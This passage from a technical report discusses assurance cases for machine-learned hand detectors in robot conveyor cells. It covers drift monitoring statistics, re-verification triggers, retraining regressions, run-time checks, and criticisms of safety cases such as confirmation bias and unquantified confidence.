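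Suppose detection is normally late in one reach in 1,000, or 1.6 times per shift. If the monitor raises an alarm at six late detections in a shift, it will give a false alarm in about one shift in 170. If the rate rises fivefold, perhaps because of a dirty lens, the chance of an alarm within one shift is 81%. If the rate only doubles, the chance is about 10% per shift, so the deterioration could go unnoticed for two weeks or more. Counting late detections over several shifts would reveal small changes sooner.

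Some changes should trigger a review before anything goes wrong. New gloves affect the detection claim, and a faster belt affects almost every claim. Moving the same network to a smaller computer should also trigger a review, because developers often store its parameters less precisely to save memory. Paterson and colleagues recommend repeating the verification on the hardware that will run the network.

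Retraining can make a detector better on average and still introduce new errors. If the new version finds 50 hands that the old one missed, but misses 5 that the old one found, its score improves, even though those 5 could all be close to the robot's arm. The developer should therefore compare the two versions image by image, test the new one on recordings it wasn't trained on, and then repeat the closed-loop tests.

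A detector inside the braking function is safest if it does not learn during work. The cell can still collect images, and the developer can train a new version elsewhere and release it after these tests. The object classifier in the ARENA demonstrator can keep learning if an independent function stops the arm in time.

A safe human demonstration does not show that the movement a robot learns from it is safe. Eder and colleagues describe a robot that learned to swing up a pendulum from a human demonstration, but its hand moved quite differently from the person's because it gripped the pendulum in another way. They argue that each new task needs its own assurance, partly through checks at run time. As with the SARA shield, these checks still depend on locating the operator correctly.

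Somebody also has to keep the written argument up to date. *ACCESS* (2024) presents a method for developing a system around an assurance case that changes with the system, and for moving some assurance activities to run time. Its case study is an underwater vehicle. Linking evidence to claims in a similar way would help in a factory, where the person who orders new gloves may not know that a safety claim depends on the gloves' colour.

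### Criticisms of safety cases

*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) summarises four criticisms from earlier work: too little guidance on constructing good arguments, confirmation bias, dependence on the regulatory culture, and poor treatment of confidence and uncertainty.

Confirmation bias is the most serious of these for the conveyor cell. The team that writes the argument usually wants to sell or use the robot, so it has a reason to collect favourable evidence and to stop looking once the argument seems complete. Writing down what would defeat each claim helps, because it commits the team in advance to what counts as evidence against it. Searching for violations also helps, because the team's hopes don't influence a good search algorithm. But the same team chooses what the search may vary, and can leave out grey gloves without noticing.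 Paterson and colleagues want people independent of the development to collect verification data intended to make the network fail. An assessor could go further and choose some of the simulated conditions and operator actions.

Applying AMLAS takes considerable effort. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies it to a pedestrian braking system, reports that the process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence for a single component. Small integrators who build a different cell for each customer may not have the resources for this. The usual suggestion is to reuse argument patterns, which are templates with gaps for the details of a particular system. Patterns also partly address the complaint about missing guidance. However, Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument where it doesn't fit can be dangerous. For example, a template written for a detector that only slows the arm would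 be misleading for one that has to stop it.

If a learned component performs a safety function, much of the effort is also unavoidable, because someone has to test the network, measure the stopping distance and watch the operators anyway. A much shorter argument is enough for an object classifier with an independent scanner.

A safety case also depends on assessors who are able and willing to challenge it. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) reports that NASA researchers consider assurance cases the most suitable method for increasingly autonomous systems, whereas the EU's aviation safety agency did not explicitly mention them in its guidance on machine learning. Without critical scrutiny, a well-written safety case may give a factory more confidence than the evidence justifies.

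The complaint about unquantified confidence is partly justified. Suppose an engineer is 95% sure of each of the six claims for the conveyor cell. The probability that all six are true is then between 70% and 95%, depending on how the doubts are related, and about 74% if they are independent. A reader who looks at the claims one at a time could easily overestimate this probability. But a false claim doesn't necessarily lead to an injury, because another safeguard may still stop the arm.

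Hawkins and colleagues respond to this problem in SACE by marking the points in an argument that need a separate justification for confidence, such as whether the list of hazards is complete. This shows a reader where the doubts are, but not how large they are. Paterson and colleagues also cite work by Dong and colleagues that calculates probabilities of failure for learned components. These probabilities are useful for detection and stopping, where a developer can count failures. A percentage for the completeness of the hazard list would mostly express the engineer's opinion. Stating who looked for hazards, for how long, and what they found last would be more informative.
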